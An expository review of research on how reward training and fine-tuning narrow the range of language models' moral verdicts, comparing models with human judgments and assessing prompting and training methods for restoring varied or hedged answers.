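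Reward training may still have caused some of the loss at SFT. DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, one of Think's teachers, so R1's answers may already have become less varied before Think was trained on them. SFT would then have taught Think to reproduce that narrower range. Testing this would require SFT on the same prompts with answers from people, or from teachers that had never been through reinforcement learning.

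The SFT model usually becomes the reference model for reward training. If its verdicts on the dilemma split 94/6 and the reward favours neither verdict, the target split is also 94/6, for any β and for either forward or reverse KL. A developer who wants to preserve the base model's mix of verdicts therefore has to check the SFT data first.

The loss of variety at the DPO stage in Instruct doesn't establish whether reverse KL is responsible either. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to an objective that is mode seeking by construction. But DPO's exact target is already narrow when β is small and one response consistently wins, so the loss could come from the target, how the model is fitted to it, or both.

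### What the measures miss

A 78% fall in semantic distance doesn't mean that 78% of the moral disagreement has gone, because embeddings respond strongly to subject and style. If one sample from a base model drifts from the promotion dilemma into office gossip and another drifts into a list of job vacancies, the distance between them is large even if neither gives a verdict. A trained model that stays on the subject would score much lower, even if its answers split 60/40 between Yes and No. Karouzos and colleagues also distinguish the statistical spread of outputs from the range of viewpoints, and acknowledge that they can't tell which perspectives disappeared.

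The lexical measure went in the opposite direction. On PRISM it rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.74 in Think, which means the trained model used more varied wording for responses that were closer in meaning.

The logical score looks better suited to verdicts. It is close to 0 when responses imply one another, 1 when they are logically unrelated, and above 1 when contradictions outnumber implications. On PRISM it fell only slightly, from 1.09 in the base model to 1.04 in Think and 0.95 in Instruct. The researchers note that Think's responses still contradict one another, but they can't say whether this reflects several genuine positions or incoherence. They interpret Instruct's score as a sign that its responses have become more alike in position as well as wording.

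Small changes in this score are hard to interpret, however. The classifier compares sentences in matching positions, such as the third sentence of each response, and most such pairs have little logical connection. Suppose that each response to the dilemma has 20 sentences, one of which gives the verdict, and that the score averages over all of them. With ten Yes and six No responses, half of the 120 pairs of responses disagree. Removing all of that disagreement would lower the score by only about 0.05, even with a perfect classifier. Think's score fell by 0.05 on PRISM, which could mean that its responses lost all their disagreement over verdicts or none of it.

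### Bad answers removed and positions merged

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that most of the apparent loss of variety is harmless, because alignment removes irrelevant and unhelpful responses and combines the useful content of many short responses into a single long one.

One study compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on two sets of questions. ConflictingQA has 434 short yes-or-no questions on controversial topics, and LIMA-OE has 50 open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history was. Five responses to the same ConflictingQA question had an average word overlap of 0.17 in the base model and 0.36 in the chat model. On the same question set, GPT-4's helpfulness rating rose from 2.2 out of 5 for the base model to 4.8 for the chat model, and the average response grew from 37 words to 412.

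The researchers tested whether the chat model had dropped anything useful from the base model's responses. They used word overlap and GPT-4's judgement to measure how much of each base-model response the chat model's response covered. GPT-4 usually rated base-model responses as unhelpful when they contained material that the chat model left out. Helpful base-model responses mostly repeated what was already in the chat model's response.

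They then classified each response to ConflictingQA as yes, no, both or other. The base model mostly took one side, whereas most of the chat model's responses presented both. The chat model's five responses to a question were also more consistent with each other. By the two standards from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, the chat model had less distributional pluralism and more Overton pluralism.

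The chat model gives both sides in a single answer, whereas the base model would usually have given only one. This is a serious objection to treating any fall in variety as a loss of moral views.

The measurements leave several gaps, though. Coverage measures what information a response contains, not which answer it recommends. A response that mentions loyalty to the friend and then recommends telling the colleague covers most of what a No response contains, but it still recommends Yes. The category "both" can also hide a preference, since a model might present both sides every time and lean towards Yes every time. If GPT-4 rates a brief, one-sided answer as unhelpful because it is brief and one-sided, then the test itself partly produces the finding that only unhelpful content disappeared. With five samples per question, a position that the model takes 10% of the time would be missing from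 59% of the sets.

Merging also can't easily explain the survey results of Sorensen and colleagues, whose models had to choose a single letter. Some questions let the model avoid taking a side, for example by answering that the morality of divorce depends on the situation, but a question about a president's policy only let it approve or disapprove. The loss of spread on questions like that must be a change in how the model distributes its choices. It is less certain how much this matters for ordinary use, because few people ask an assistant to reply with a letter.

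Lake and colleagues also gave the base model a prompt with three example exchanges that showed it how an assistant replies. This raised word overlap from 0.17 to 0.23 on ConflictingQA, about a third of the way to the chat model's level, and from 0.11 to 0.24 on LIMA-OE, more than half the way to the chat model's 0.34. Part of the apparent effect of SFT may therefore come from telling the model what kind of text to write, which a prompt can do without changing any weights. Giving the base model such a prompt would make the comparison a fairer test of what training removes.

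On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could separate the variety lost by removing errors from the variety lost among correct answers. They estimate that the share lost among correct answers ranged from under 10% on HumanEval to 83% on a test of following instructions, with mathematics at around 60%. They conclude that quality control and harmful narrowing both occur, in proportions that depend on the task. They couldn't make this estimate for PRISM, where it would matter most for moral diversity, because PRISM has no correct answers to filter by.

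A direct test would combine the two designs by putting moral dilemmas to each Olmo 3 checkpoint at a temperature of 1 with no top-p cut-off. The base model would need a few example exchanges so that it answers the question. Researchers would label each response separately for whether it presents both sides and for the verdict it finally recommends, and would count refusals and irrelevant text separately. If the recommended verdicts stayed near 60/40 after SFT while the irrelevant text disappeared, most of the loss on PRISM would be quality control. If almost every response after SFT recommended Yes, SFT would have removed the minority verdict before any reward or preference training.

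## Comparing released models with people on moral dilemmas

Companies rarely publish the earlier checkpoints of their commercial models, so researchers often compare the finished model with people instead. The result depends on which people they choose and can't show which stage of training narrowed the range of the model's verdicts.

### Thirty-two judgments per dilemma

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* takes its dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict in their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with a verdict and a reason. The researchers built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from 22,451 posts published in the second half of 2024. It has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. Each judgment is either "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

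Language models are trained on a lot of Reddit text and might reproduce memorised verdicts from the forum. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post without the forum's usual language, then asked it three times whether the rewritten post came from the forum. They kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never identified, so the dataset may not be typical even of this forum.

They then asked each model for a verdict as many times as people had judged the dilemma, and measured

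gap = |share of people answering "acceptable" − share of the model's samples answering "acceptable"|

At a temperature of 1, the average gap was 0.23 for OpenAI's o1, 0.24 for o3-mini and 0.25 for GPT-4o-mini. The other models, including three versions of Claude, had gaps between 0.29 and 0.34. A panel that pooled answers from all the models had the smallest gap, at 0.22. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender gave a gap of 0.29, so a lack of demographic variety doesn't seem to explain the mismatch.

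### What an average gap of 0.25 means

If people split evenly and a model always answers "acceptable", the gap is |0.5 − 1| = 0.5, the largest possible for an even split. If 95% of people agree and the model always gives their verdict, the gap is 0.05. The dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas in five bands of agreement, from 50–60% to 90–100%, so it is easy to work out the scores of two imaginary models, one that always gives the majority's verdict and one that flips a fair coin.

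| | Average gap, all dilemmas | Gap where people are most divided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 0.23 to 0.25 | about 0.34 |
| Panel of models | 0.22 | about 0.3 |
| Always the majority's verdict | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Fair coin (ignoring sampling noise) | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Both imaginary models average 0.25, although one always gives the same verdict on a given dilemma and the other gives verdicts that don't depend on the dilemma. The overall average therefore doesn't measure how narrow a model is.

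The dilemmas that divide people most are more informative. When people split evenly, a gap of 0.34 means that the model gives one verdict 84% of the time and the other 16%. An average gap of 0.34 across such dilemmas could also come from a model that gives one verdict every time on 68% of them and splits evenly on the rest. The researchers report that even the best models often settled on a single verdict in these cases, usually "acceptable".

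They conclude that models tend to approximate majority opinion, but their results at a temperature of zero suggest that this is only partly right. At that setting, where verdicts hardly vary, GPT-4o-mini's average gap was 0.34, compared with the 0.25 it would have had if it had always sided with the majority. It must therefore have sided with the minority on some dilemmas, about 18% of them if it did so equally often at every level of agreement. The gap reflects both too little variety and, on some dilemmas, a preference for the less popular side.

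The human shares are also uncertain. With 32 judgments, an even split has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Forum commenters are also self-selected and can read one another's verdicts before writing their own, so an even split among them is weak evidence of an even split in any wider population.

Even with a better sample, matching the share of people who give each verdict is only one possible aim. Another is Overton pluralism, which means presenting the range of reasonable views in a single response. The researchers suggest this as a promising approach for users who ask only once, but models get no credit for it here because the test requires a verdict.

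### The values in the explanations

People and models also gave reasons for their verdicts. The researchers used a classifier to extract the moral values in these reasons, such as honesty or care, and grouped 3,783 expressions into 60 values. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's own top ten. The two lists shared nine values. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

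The difference within a single dilemma was smaller. On a scale where 1 means all the values appear equally often, the average entropy was 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people. A narrow set of values can also support different verdicts. In the promotion dilemma, honesty favours telling the colleague, but respect could support either answer, depending on whether it means respect for the colleague or for the friend.

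To widen the range of both values and verdicts, the researchers developed a prompting method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. They first counted how often each value appeared in people's reasons across the whole dataset. For each topic, they then fitted a separate distribution over the values, with a Dirichlet prior that kept it fairly close to the overall frequencies. For every human judgment on a dilemma, they drew a profile with a weight for each value from the distribution for that dilemma's topic. They included this profile in the prompt and instructed the model to judge the dilemma entirely by those weights.

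The average gap fell from the model panel's 22 percentage points to 8, which the paper reports as a 64.3% improvement. On the most divided dilemmas it fell from 31 points to 5. The top ten values' share of mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%, and entropy rose to 0.52. Profiles built from the six broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral judgment, gave no improvement, so the finer list of values seems to have mattered.

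The 5-point gap on divided dilemmas is surprisingly small. Even if a model's true probabilities exactly equalled the observed human shares, 32 samples would produce an average gap of about 7 points by chance. A gap of 5 points is plausible only if those dilemmas had about twice as many judgments as the average one. The value frequencies also came from the reasons people gave for the test dilemmas, so a fairer test would use new dilemmas. Even so, the method changes only the prompt, so the models could evidently still produce the less common verdict when the prompt gave a reason for it.

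### Choosing between two patients

An experiment can give everyone the same cases, whereas Reddit users choose which posts to answer. *Who Gets the Kidney?* uses 14 pairs of patients from an earlier study with human participants. The patients differ in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependents, and only one in each pair can receive the kidney. The researchers asked each model all 14 questions in one conversation and repeated the conversation 60 times.

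On average, people chose the less popular patient in a pair 17.31% of the time. Eight models chose their own less frequent option between 0.24% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the time. Each model could see its earlier answers in the conversation, and following them may account for some of its consistency. But the conversations were separate, so this doesn't explain why a model made the same choices in nearly all 60 conversations.

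The models' choices also didn't always match the majority's. When one patient was better on every attribute, people were nearly unanimous and the models made the same choice. But for most models, the cases designed to divide people included some in which the model consistently chose the patient most people had rejected. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while people made exceptions, for example when the younger patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer. A model that applies one consideration so strictly will give the same answer every time, whether or not most people agree.

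A higher temperature made little difference. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o chose the same patient in all ten runs for 12 of the 14 pairs. However, for two pairs it chose one patient in every run at a temperature of 1 and the other in every run at 0 and 2. Temperature alone could hardly cause such a reversal, so the runs probably differed in some other way, which makes this check less reliable.

### Offering a way not to decide

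People can split 60/40 on a dilemma even if each of them is certain. One version of the task therefore included a third option, flipping a coin, to measure hesitation within a person. People chose the coin flip at a fairly steady rate across the pairs. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it much less often than people did, and the other models almost never chose it.

The researchers wondered whether models simply disliked the idea of a coin flip, so they tried four other options:

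- Both patients deserve the kidney.
- Neither patient deserves the kidney.
- Both patients are too similar.
- I need more information.

Models still rarely chose not to decide, although the wording had some effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Removing the memory of earlier questions produced a few more coin flips, but in an odd pattern. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, flipped a coin every time for two pairs in which the patients differed only in how much they drank. A model that always flips a coin on one question and never on another is following a fixed rule about when to abstain rather than hesitating.

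Fine-tuning four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions made them choose the coin flip much more often. The researchers considered the result poorly calibrated, because more than 60% of the models' coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of people's coin flips. But these figures don't establish poor calibration. Suppose 20% of people flip a coin on every pair, and a model does the same with no information about who is deciding. Its rate of coin flipping would match the population's on every pair, yet 80% of its coin flips would come in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and it would miss 80% of people's coin flips. A fairer test would compare the models' rate of coin flipping with people's for each pair of patients.

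### The same conflict in different words

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how stable models' verdicts are when a post is changed, which can help show whether near-unanimity across repeated samples reflects a settled view. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum in 11 ways each. Three were trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather. Two changed the narration, either to the third person or to a first-person account without the forum's language. The other six added a line meant to influence the verdict, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted."

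Four models judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. They could also decline to give a verdict. The table shows how often each model's verdict differed from its verdict on the original post. The first row shows how often a model's verdict varied across three runs on an unchanged post. The last two rows come from a smaller test in which only the instructions changed.

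| What changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Trivial details | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| A persuasive line | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Narration | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |

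GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96% of the posts, but its verdict changed in 17% of cases when the narration changed. Repeated sampling with one wording would therefore make its verdicts look much more stable than they are. Posts with mixed verdicts in repeated runs were more likely to get a different verdict when the narration changed, but the correlation for GPT-4.1 was only 0.23.

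In one post, the narrator questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her anxious. Three of the four models said no one was at fault. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him. Across all the posts, this kind of self-defence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. It isn't obvious that a model should ignore such a line, since a lack of doubt may reveal something about the narrator. Verdicts that change with the narration are harder to defend because the events stay the same.

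Across the 11 rewrites, 12.4% of verdicts changed, but only 58% of those changes, or about 7% of all verdicts, reversed whether the narrator was to blame. The rest moved between related categories, such as from "the narrator" to "everyone". The researchers also say they tailored the instructions to the form of narration, so the 24.3% may partly reflect the new instructions.

When the researchers gave the models no instructions, 55% of verdicts differed from the original ones. The share blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and many responses offered support and practical advice instead. Another model had to infer these verdicts from the text, and two people who labelled a sample agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time. Labelling errors therefore probably inflate the 55%, but they can't fully explain such a large fall in blame.

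For the Moral Dilemma Dataset, people read the original first-person posts, but the models read condensed retellings, and the published examples are all in the third person. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that third-person narration changed 27.3% of verdicts, so some of the gap between models and people may come from the retelling.

They also complicate the idea that a model gives a single narrow verdict. Users with the same conflict would describe it differently and could get different verdicts. But the differences would depend partly on how each user told the story, which is a poor substitute for a range of moral positions. Whether this instability also counts against treating the spread of a model's answers as credence is a separate question.

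### Irrelevant stories before the question

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, kept the wording of the dilemma the same and changed only the text before it. The idea comes from psychology experiments in which a pleasant smell or the noise of a lawnmower affected how willing people were to help. They collected 30 short stories and 30 images, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A pleasant story might describe a quiet breakfast, and an unpleasant one a drunk stranger grabbing your sleeve at a station.

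The researchers placed the stories before the scenarios from the survey by Scherrer and colleagues, which has 687 clear cases and 680 ambiguous ones. For the clear cases in which one action followed a moral rule and the other broke it, the table shows the average probability of the action that followed the rule. The researchers also tested the base versions of three of the models.

| Model | No story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
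|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 72.3% | 64.8% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 72.3% | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, base | 65.5% | 60.2% | 58.7% |

The abstract's figure of over 30% refers to Llama, whose probability fell by about 30 percentage points after an unpleasant story. But it also fell by 20 points after a neutral one, so most of the effect came from having any extra text before the question. GPT-4.1 barely changed, and the effects on it were also small in the other tests, so the large shifts may be a weakness of small models. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't consistently help. In a test of 50 scenarios, letting Qwen reason before answering reduced the effect of an unpleasant story from about 7 points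 to 1.

On the ambiguous scenarios, an unpleasant story lowered the average by five points or less in every model. Individual verdicts may have changed more, because shifts towards the rule on some dilemmas and away from it on others can cancel out in the average.

Much larger changes appeared in a separate test on 250 posts from the Reddit forum. Without a story, Qwen assigned a probability of 48.5% to the verdict that the narrator was at fault. The probability was 22.1% with a neutral story and 12.4% with an unpleasant one. The corresponding figures for GPT-4.1 were 6.1%, 5.7% and 5.4%.

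This is the only one of the four studies that includes base models, so it allows a comparison of models before and after post-training. Post-training raised the probability of following the rule by 24 to 33 percentage points when there was no story, but its effect on sensitivity to the story was inconsistent. An unpleasant story lowered the probability by 10 points in base Gemma and 2 points in post-trained Gemma, but by 5 points in base Llama and 30 points in post-trained Llama.

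The base models' lower figures may partly reflect a preference for one answer letter. The researchers averaged over both orders of the options, so a model that always answered A would score 50%. The narrowing is also mostly welcome in these clear cases, where one option might be to ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers didn't test the base models on the ambiguous scenarios, where a narrower spread could mean losing a defensible position.

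## Getting varied or hedged moral answers from a trained model

A model that answers No to the promotion dilemma in every sample may still be able to argue for Yes. Dynamic Moral Profiling, for example, recovered less common verdicts by changing only the prompt. So the claim that training erased a position could mean that the position now almost never appears in samples, that single responses no longer express uncertainty about the question, or that the weights no longer hold the information needed to recover the position. These changes can occur separately. A model might answer No every time, for instance, but add in every response that the question is a close one.

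### Reversing the optimum

The formula for the optimum of reward training with a KL penalty can be solved for the reference model:

π_ref(y) ∝ π*(y) exp(−r(y)/β)

Anyone who knew the rewards and β could therefore recover the original distribution exactly from the optimal policy. In the dilemma, with No earning 0.5 more than Yes and β = 0.1, the optimal policy's odds for No are about 99 to 1. Dividing them by exp(5), or about 148, gives odds of 0.67 to 1, which is the original split of 60% Yes and 40% No.

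In practice, the recovery soon fails because Yes answers become too rare. A thousand samples from that policy would contain about ten, and chance variation in that number would shift the recovered share by about eight percentage points. At β = 0.01, Yes has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²², so no practical number of samples is likely to include one.

A researcher with access to the weights could read the probability of Yes directly, but would need an accurate value to recover the base model's shares. Doubling the probability to 6 × 10⁻²² would raise the recovered share of Yes from 60% to 75%, yet it has no noticeable effect on the training objective, so training can't be relied on to correct such an error. The reward gap must also be accurate, since using 0.51 instead of 0.50 would raise the recovered share to 80%. Real training also stops short of the optimum, which probably adds much larger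 errors. A developer who wants the base model's shares would do better to keep the base checkpoint and sample from it.

### What a higher temperature can restore

Raising the sampling temperature doesn't require knowing the reward. If one token decides the verdict, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of No from 99% to 91%, and a temperature of 10 lowers it to 61%. But no temperature makes Yes more likely than No, as it was in the base model, because temperature flattens the probabilities without changing their order.

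Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) give an example of this limit in *Sample What You Say*. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8%, and raising the temperature could only have moved that towards 50%. Across their tests, the best method without further training removed 19% of the error.

Even when a model ranks the answers in the right order, the gap between their probabilities may be too wide to correct by raising the temperature. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to draw answers from distributions stated in the prompt. For some of these distributions, the log-probabilities of the top two options differed by more than 14 nats. Turning a 14-nat gap into a 70/30 split takes a temperature of about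 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, at which the less likely option would come up about once in 1,100 draws.

Temperature also affects every other token in the response, so raising it soon spoils longer text. When Slocum and colleagues raised it to 1.4 for a DPO-trained model writing two-sentence stories, one of the two examples they print broke down into fragments of code. A program could avoid this by raising the temperature only for the token that gives the verdict, provided the verdict comes first. If the model reasons before it answers, the reasoning may already have settled the verdict.

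### Distributions a model can state but not sample

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for an A with probability 70% and a B with probability 30%, all 200 responses were A. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70/30. Across five such tasks, the total variation distance from the target averaged 0.52 when the model simply sampled and 0.03 when it described the distribution. Prompts that named the bias, gave examples or walked the model through a sampling algorithm barely helped.

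The description half of this test is easy because the prompt contains the numbers. In a harder version, which used 100 opinion questions from Pew Research surveys, the model had to supply the numbers itself. The researchers first had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different personas, defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and pooled the answers. The distance from the real survey results was 0.46. It fell to 0.22 when they instead asked the model once for the distribution of public opinion. The personas added little variety because, in a repeated test, 57% of persona-question pairs got the same answer in all 50 attempts. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found a similar pattern on nine tasks that compare models with human data. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human data when they stated the distribution than when the researchers sampled from them.

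A model whose own answers hardly vary can therefore still retain information about how people disagree. This preserves less moral diversity than it may seem to, because the model could report that 40% of people would keep quiet about the promotion, as it would report an election result, and still never recommend keeping quiet.

Jang and colleagues also subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's and added the difference back to the base model in varying amounts. When the difference came from supervised fine-tuning, the open model OLMo-2's average distance from the stated targets was 0.236 with none of it added, 0.317 with all of it and 0.410 with 125% of it. In both OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5, the distance grew with the size of the update. But adding none of the difference gives back the base model, so the experiment can't show whether the tuned weights alone still hold the base model's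 shares.

### Verbalized Sampling

The best-known attempt to get variety back by prompting comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*. Instead of one joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities and picks among them. The paper also offers a new explanation of why variety disappears, which it calls typicality bias. Raters prefer text that feels familiar, so the reward contains an extra term:

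r(y) = r_true(y) + a log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the real quality of the response, and a (the paper writes α) is the strength of the preference for familiar text. Substituting this into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + a/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Raters' bias towards familiar text sharpens the reference model's own distribution. If the reference model splits 60/40 between two answers to a dilemma, equal rewards would preserve that split. But raters who like familiar text give the more familiar answer a higher reward, even if they have no opinion on the dilemma.

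To measure a, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate correctness and helpfulness separately. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the response that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of a was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. If we treat each verdict as a single token, a = 0.57 and β = 0.1 would raise the probability of Yes from 60% to about 94%.

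That calculation only illustrates the mechanism, because the researchers estimated *a* from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. Part of the effect may also reflect good judgement rather than bias, since text that a base model assigns a high probability may be clearer or better organised, even when two responses are equally correct. Base models gave the preferred response the higher probability more than half the time on four preference datasets, but GPT-4 had made the choices in one of them, so human psychology can't be the direct cause there. Raters also can't directly explain the losses that Karouzos and colleagues found after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

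The argument for the method is that a narrow model gives the most typical response to any request. If the request is for a joke, that response is one particular joke, but a request for a distribution of jokes gets a varied list. *Verbalized Sampling* proves that such a list could reproduce the base model's distribution exactly, but the proof assumes that the model writes down the right probabilities.

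In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling raised a score for differences in meaning from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems, from 22.2 to 34.7 for stories and from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes. According to the paper, it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Human raters also found the results more varied, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. The researchers also tested the method on 40 questions with many correct answers. Asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet gave California 95 times. With Verbalized Sampling, it gave California five times and named 20 different states.

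Much of this gain comes from asking for a list. Over the 40 questions, direct requests covered 10% of the correct answers, lists without probabilities 64% and Verbalized Sampling 67%. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the method separately and found that it did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers. On one set of simple questions, 50 answers from GPT-4o covered 84% with stated probabilities and 90% without them.

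The stated probabilities matter much more for a dilemma with two verdicts. Any list of different answers will contain both Yes and No, so choosing from it at random gives a 50/50 split whatever the base model's split was. If the base model's split was 60/40, only the stated probabilities could recover it.

The closest test of this used conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to a children's charity. Models played the person being persuaded, and the researchers compared their donations with those of real people. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), direct prompting scored 0.39 on average. Drawing a reply at random from the candidates the model listed lowered the score to 0.20, and drawing according to the stated probabilities lowered it to 0.25. The two versions also differed in how many candidates the model listed, so the comparison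 doesn't isolate the effect of the probabilities, but it gives no sign that they helped. The paper's main experiments don't include moral dilemmas.

### Training for a spread of answers

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, change the training instead of the prompt. They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including surveys, people's ratings of chatbot replies, poems and random draws. Each training example starts with a task description, followed by several answers from the same source, often the same person. The model learns to predict the answers but not the description or the questions.

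The model predicts the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by matching the source's distribution of answers. It can then use earlier answers to narrow its predictions of later ones. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, as in supervised fine-tuning, but the data contain many answers to the same request instead of one good reply. The model makes only one pass through the data, because repeated passes would teach it to memorise particular answers.

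The researchers tuned three base models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on sources left out of training. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' answers and people's answers on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of cross-national survey questions also used in the earlier comparison of base and aligned models.

| Model | Base | Standard instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
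|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in ten comparisons, matched it in ten and did worse in one. When the prompt gave no examples, base models put only about half their probability on valid answers, compared with more than 90% after Spectrum Tuning. When asked for 100 responses to each of 22 open-ended requests, the tuned Gemma gave 40.5 different valid answers on average, compared with 6.2 for the standard instruction-tuned version.

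All these models started from base weights, so their training didn't have to reverse the usual loss of variety. One additional experiment started from the instruction-tuned weights, and the average divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as when training started from the base models. Further training could therefore restore the match with people after ordinary post-training. However, the new data included many real people's opinions, so they may have supplied some of the missing information.

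A stricter test would train a narrowed model only on things like coins and dice and then put moral dilemmas to it. If its verdicts returned to the base model's shares, the information must have been in the weights all along, because the training data contained nothing about morality. The method in *Sample What You Say* would suit this test. It compares each sampled answer with the rest of the group and sets

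reward = 2 × (target share − share among the other responses)

If the target is 60% Yes and 14 of 16 responses say Yes, each Yes earns a reward of −0.53 and each No earns +0.67. After such training, the model's probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, much closer to the 0.5% in the prompt. The improvement carried over to kinds of distribution not in the training data and to opinion distributions stated in the prompt. But Arabi and colleagues always state the target, so their results don't show what happens when the model has to supply the percentages itself.

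Models trained with Spectrum Tuning generally score below instruction-tuned models on standard tests of ability, at about the level of base models, and they often miss precise instructions such as a word limit. Their answers also depend on the description they are given. If it says that the answers come from American adults, the model should approximate the American split on the promotion dilemma, so its output is in effect a forecast of other people's verdicts.

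### Several positions in one response

A user who asks a question once sees only one sample, however varied the model's distribution of answers is. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, therefore train a model to set out several positions in each response. They started from ValuePrism, a dataset that pairs 31,000 everyday situations with 218,000 relevant values, rights and duties, written by a language model and then reviewed by people. They removed duplicates and added missing views, giving each situation at least five perspectives.

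Each response first lists its perspectives and then summarises them in ordinary prose. The reward has three parts:

- Coverage, worth up to 1.5, depends on the share of reference perspectives that the response includes. A small text-comparison model pairs each perspective in the response with at most one reference, and a pair counts only if each is the other's best match.
- Uniqueness, worth up to 0.3, depends on how many of the listed perspectives differ from one another.
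- Format, worth up to 0.2, rewards the expected layout.

The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 examples to teach the model the layout, then trained it with GRPO on 12,000 situations. When they left out the uniqueness reward, the responses kept getting longer because the model padded its list to match more references.

A separate classifier then judged how far the responses expressed each reference perspective. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 21.0 to 47.2 out of 100 after training. When explicitly asked for several perspectives, the untrained version scored only 27.3 and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2. But GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the trained Qwen3-8B on a separate benchmark of social and political questions (0.441 against 0.428), so the smaller model's lead in the classifier scores was probably due partly to its familiarity with the style of the references.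 The trained model still did much better there than the untrained version, which scored 0.337.

This approach avoids the main problem with reward training. If the best-scoring response contains the disagreement, a policy that converges on that response still shows every user both sides, and a small β does not narrow the range of positions. But coverage has the same weakness as in the comparison by Lake and colleagues, because a response can mention a perspective and give it hardly any weight. The choice of views to include also depends on the references, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may lean towards the values of majority groups.

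### "I lean Yes, about 60%"

Suppose a trained model answers the promotion dilemma with "I lean Yes, about 60%" in every sample. A researcher who counts verdicts would record 100% Yes and zero entropy, as they would for a model that always gives an unqualified Yes. Yet each user learns that the question is close. If the model instead gave an unqualified Yes in 60% of samples and an unqualified No in the other 40%, users would get conflicting answers, and none would learn that the answer could have been different. The hedged answer is more informative for someone who asks only once, provided the 60% reflects how close the question is.

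A model's stated probability may not reflect its uncertainty about a moral question. Raters might like modest-sounding answers, in which case reward training could teach the model to answer "about 60%" whenever a question looks controversial. The first check is whether the figure varies sensibly between dilemmas. A model that gives 60% for a white lie, a kidney transplant and a stolen promotion alike has only learned a phrase. If it assigns 60% to telling a colleague about missing credit, it should also assign 40% to keeping quiet when the question is reversed. Irrelevant details, such as a remark about the weather, shouldn't change the figure, but news that the colleague is about to lose her job over the missing credit probably should.

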